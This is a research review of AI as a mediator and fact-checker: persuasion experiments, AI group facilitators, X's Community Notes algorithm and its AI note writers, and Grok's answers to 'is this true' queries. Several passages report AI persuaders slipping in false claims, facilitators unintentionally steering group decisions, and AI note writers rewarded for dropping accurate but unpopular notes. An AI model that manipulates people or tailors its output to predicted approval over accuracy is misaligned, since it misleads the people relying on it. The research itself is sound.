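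This finding is worrying for anyone who wants AI to settle factual disputes. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Being able to inspect reasons protects people only if they can spot bad ones, and these participants mostly couldn't. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' feeling that the other party had made things up.

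When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to help a committee that votes on the day it uses the AI.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, and another had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. (These points are not comparable with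 the points on Hackenburg's 100-point scale.)

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The economist in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly asks why, if AI persuades so well in studies, there is no sign of it outside them. This reassurance doesn't extend to mediation, because people come to a mediator to discuss the disputed subject and expect to read what it writes. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison.

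### From one listener to a group

The persuasion experiments don't show how a mediator would affect a group. The models in Hackenburg's experiments were told to persuade people of one side, and each person talked to the AI alone. In a group discussion, a member who knows the AI is wrong can object in front of everyone. The Habermas Machine lacks this protection because its participants never talk to each other.

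People may also be less willing to object to an AI than to a person. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model argued with participants about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

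A shared mediator can also push everyone in the same direction, and a measure of agreement won't detect this. If two overseers put the chance of a fault at 30% and 70%, and the mediator raises both estimates by 13 points, they end up at 43% and 83%, still 40 points apart.

It is less clear whether an AI has this influence when it isn't told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no measurable effect from a model's own political leaning, although the same models changed people's opinions when told to argue a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that even a non-directive AI shifted opinions in spoken conversations by about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. *Just the Facts* (2026) is more relevant to beliefs about facts. It found that an AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, and it detected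 no difference between this AI and one that was trying to persuade. An AI that tried to persuade without evidence was much less effective. A mediator that supplies information will therefore probably change people's beliefs even if nobody intends it to, which is good only if the information is correct.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that AI facilitators unintentionally influenced group decisions. In the main comparison, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities, with and without an AI facilitator. Disagreements on this question are mostly about values. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but it changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under one style of facilitation and 3.8 points less under another. Based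 on the transcripts, the facilitators seem to have given members' proposals, including unusual ones, extra weight by repeating them.

The participants preferred having a facilitator and reported more trust in the process. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. They complained mainly about interruptions and long messages, not bias. The facilitators weren't designed to favour a charity, so these complaints don't show whether people would notice a deliberate slant.

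A limited search found no experiments with a deliberately slanted group facilitator. Evidence on participants who try to manipulate the facilitator is also thin. Parisi and colleagues name this risk but did not test it, and Tessler and colleagues named the same risk for the Habermas Machine. The hiring task would be a good first test of both problems. Researchers could secretly set the facilitator to favour one candidate, or pay one member to get a wrong candidate chosen, then count the wrong unanimous votes and ask the other members whether they had noticed anything.

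## AI in factual disputes on social media

AI systems take part in factual disputes on the social network X, where the people arguing often have a side to defend and have not volunteered for a study. Some systems write notes correcting misleading posts, and human volunteers rate the notes. Others answer users who publicly ask them whether a post is true.

### How X decides which notes to show

X launched its Community Notes programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note under the post only if enough people with different points of view find it helpful.

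In the pilot, the notes with the most helpful ratings won. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, review evidence that volunteers favoured notes by political allies and marked down those by opponents. X then adopted a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours text rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and, as the explainer *Community Notes by X* describes, treats each one as a sum of four terms:

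rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without being given their politics. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once, and the resulting viewpoint scale runs roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). When left-leaning raters praise a note that right-leaning raters reject, the model attributes the praise to viewpoint, so the praise adds little to the note's helpfulness term. The decision to display a note depends mainly on that term.

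Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and 100 people rate each note, 90 of them on the left (viewpoint −1) and 10 on the right (viewpoint +1).

| Note | Ratings from the left | Ratings from the right | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised by the left only | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Praised by the left, lukewarm on the right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
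| Praised by both | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the basic version of the algorithm, a note needs a helpfulness of about 0.40 to be displayed, so only the last one qualifies. X has since added further scoring stages and rules. The real algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero, and a note needs a good number of ratings to overcome this.

Approval from both sides is better evidence that a note is accurate than approval from a simple majority. If a person would approve any note that embarrasses the other party, their approval of one is not evidence that it is accurate, and the algorithm discounts it. But a true note that one side refuses to accept scores 0, the same as a false note that only one side believes, and a false note that appeals to both sides can pass.

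### Accuracy, deadlock and sabotage

The notes that volunteers write seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 and vaccines. In 2024, Allen and colleagues examined notes on this subject and found 97% of them entirely accurate. That study predates AI note writers, and it covered a subject on which authoritative sources are easy to find.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of the notes written in the programme's first four years were undecided and still needed more ratings, while 8.3% had reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours. Donald Trump's post of his own mugshot in August 2023 received 90 notes, more than any other post, and X displayed none of them. In a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the research group ISD reported that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.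 ISD suspects that people trust the programme partly because it stays out of such disputes, and that it could lose that trust by displaying more notes.

The system also can't settle a dispute in favour of the post. Volunteers may write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent the note from appearing under the post, however highly people rate it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes defending some of those posts, and the public saw none of them.

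Because a note needs support from both sides to be displayed, organized groups can block a true note more easily than they can get a false one displayed. If five of the ten right-leaning raters in the example switched from "helpful" to "not helpful", the note that everybody liked would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and disappear, even though 95 of 100 people would still be in favour. In June 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers had asked its subscribers to vote down a note refuting one of its claims. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another one, though they couldn't see how subscribers voted.

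Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) attribute part of the problem to the Community Notes algorithm giving all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, they propose a version meant to resist manipulation and need fewer ratings.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, which are labelled as AI-written. People still rate the notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that the daily number of helpful notes from humans and AI combined rose by 86% in the year after the launch. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which owns X. Their figure compares two dates, so it doesn't show how many notes people would have written without the AI.

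In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues infer from the AI-only share that human volunteers saw no need to offer an alternative, but some volunteers may have stopped competing with the AI because it was faster.

The company's AI note writer tries to predict raters' approval at almost every step. One model, trained on which earlier posts received helpful notes, picks the posts to write notes for. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft notes. One of them has extra training on what raters have liked. Another model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful. Once raters can vote on a note, a program checks the votes every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three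 ratings. The Habermas Machine also selects text by predicted approval, but the company's system does more to check facts. Its drafting models must find sources, and a separate step compares pictures in the post with pictures in the source.

These checks should catch many errors. They don't protect an accurate note that one side will dislike, because the writer has an incentive to skip the post, drop the draft or delete the note. Outside developers face the same incentive. X sets their daily quota by "hit rate", the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that received enough attention to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human volunteers make the final decision, but only on the notes that reach them. SpaceXAI has published the writer's code, so researchers could run it and have fact-checkers examine the drafts it discards.

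The best independent evidence comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months, starting in November 2025, and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. It shrank towards both extremes, and the fitted curve implies that raters far to the right preferred the human notes. The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

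Despite the better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in display rates was too small to distinguish from chance. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. These results all measure raters' opinions and don't show whether the AI notes were more accurate.

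### Notes that people and AI revise together

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok either revises it or leaves it unchanged. This is closer to the mediation that Critch and Krueger had in mind, because people can object to a draft and see it change. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first 19,146 versions of these notes, written for 10,600 posts.

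Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1.2% of those expressing a moral or personal judgement, so it roughly separated disagreements about beliefs from disagreements about values. Later versions of notes scored higher than first drafts, and the largest gains came after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim or whether the post needed a note. However, suggestions that people could verify improved the score no more than those they couldn't. If the revisions were making notes more accurate, verifiable suggestions would probably have helped more, although the analysis covered only 285 revisions.

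Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A shortage of raters seems to be one cause. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since about three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had attracted no other notes and may have been harder or less visible.

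A draft note can spread a false claim even if volunteers never approve it. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated television footage of a Boston protest to 2017. The rating system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted.

### Asking Grok to settle an argument

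Anyone on X can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer, usually within about a minute. "Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 by purpose. Users requested information in 36.6% of them, asked Grok to verify something in 17.8%, and engaged in debate in 12.5%, a category that includes questions such as "who is right?" About four in five messages were replies in an existing conversation.

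Some of these questions have no factual answer. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) found in *@GROKSET* that people often used Grok as a judge in political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok named one. Requests to check a post are more clearly about facts. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 89.8% of the answered queries were about whether a stated claim was true, and most of the rest were about quotations or images.

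Grok called 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and rarely declined to judge (2.1%). Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches. Grok fills a gap that Community Notes leaves, because it can confirm that a post is accurate and it replies quickly. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

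Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service that also answered questions on X. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3% on 188 posts, so Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. But because the fact-checkers disagreed on about four posts in ten, matching one of them is weak evidence of being right. A joint verdict from a panel that examined the evidence together would be a better standard. The later figures are for Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced.

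Performance also varies with the material. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers the war that began with the attack on Iran in February 2026, gives examples of Grok failing to detect manipulated images and others of it answering correctly by citing human fact-checkers.

Grok models write many of the AI-generated notes, so Grok's verdicts and those notes are not independent evidence. If one of those notes contains a mistake, Grok may repeat it when a volunteer asks whether the note is accurate.

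### Whether the losing side accepts the verdict

Wack and Warren did not observe whether people believed the answers they got. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 that they made by calling on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack, compared with none of the Grok corrections. But people chose for themselves when to call on Grok, and the absence of attacks doesn't mean that anyone was persuaded. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversation, so Grok's corrections may have drawn fewer attacks partly because people were more likely to ignore them.

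Experiments offer better evidence of belief change. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 people in the United States and found that their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X itself, Republicans were more likely to consult Grok and Democrats to consult Perplexity. The two services directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so in some disputes each side could cite a service that agreed with it.

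*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether the political slant of a fact-checking chatbot matters. The study used two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One was told to reflect left-leaning views and restricted to left-leaning news sources, and the other was given the equivalent right-leaning instructions and sources. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. In two experiments with 705 people in total, participants rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust again. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

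| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly accepted corrections even from a chatbot whose politics they opposed. The exception was when a true headline was also far from a participant's own politics. In that case, a chatbot they saw as politically distant raised their trust in the headline by less. This is encouraging for using AI to referee between hostile camps, but a wrong verdict on a true headline shifted people's trust in it about as much as a right one. The chatbots did more good than harm because they were right between 80% and 91% of the time, not because participants could spot their mistakes.

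Participants in the study were paid to consult the chatbot in private, so none of them had to concede a point in front of an audience. Given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Many people will not choose to consult a chatbot that leans toward the other side, though they may accept its answer if they receive one.

### Public consultations

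Governments and civic groups also use Polis, an online platform that maps opinion across a large population. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group supports. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research suggesting that this kind of structured participation can help people detect misinformation by promoting reflection and consensus. But Polis does not check whether the statements are true. If every group agrees that a bridge is unsafe, an engineer still has to inspect it to find out whether they are right.
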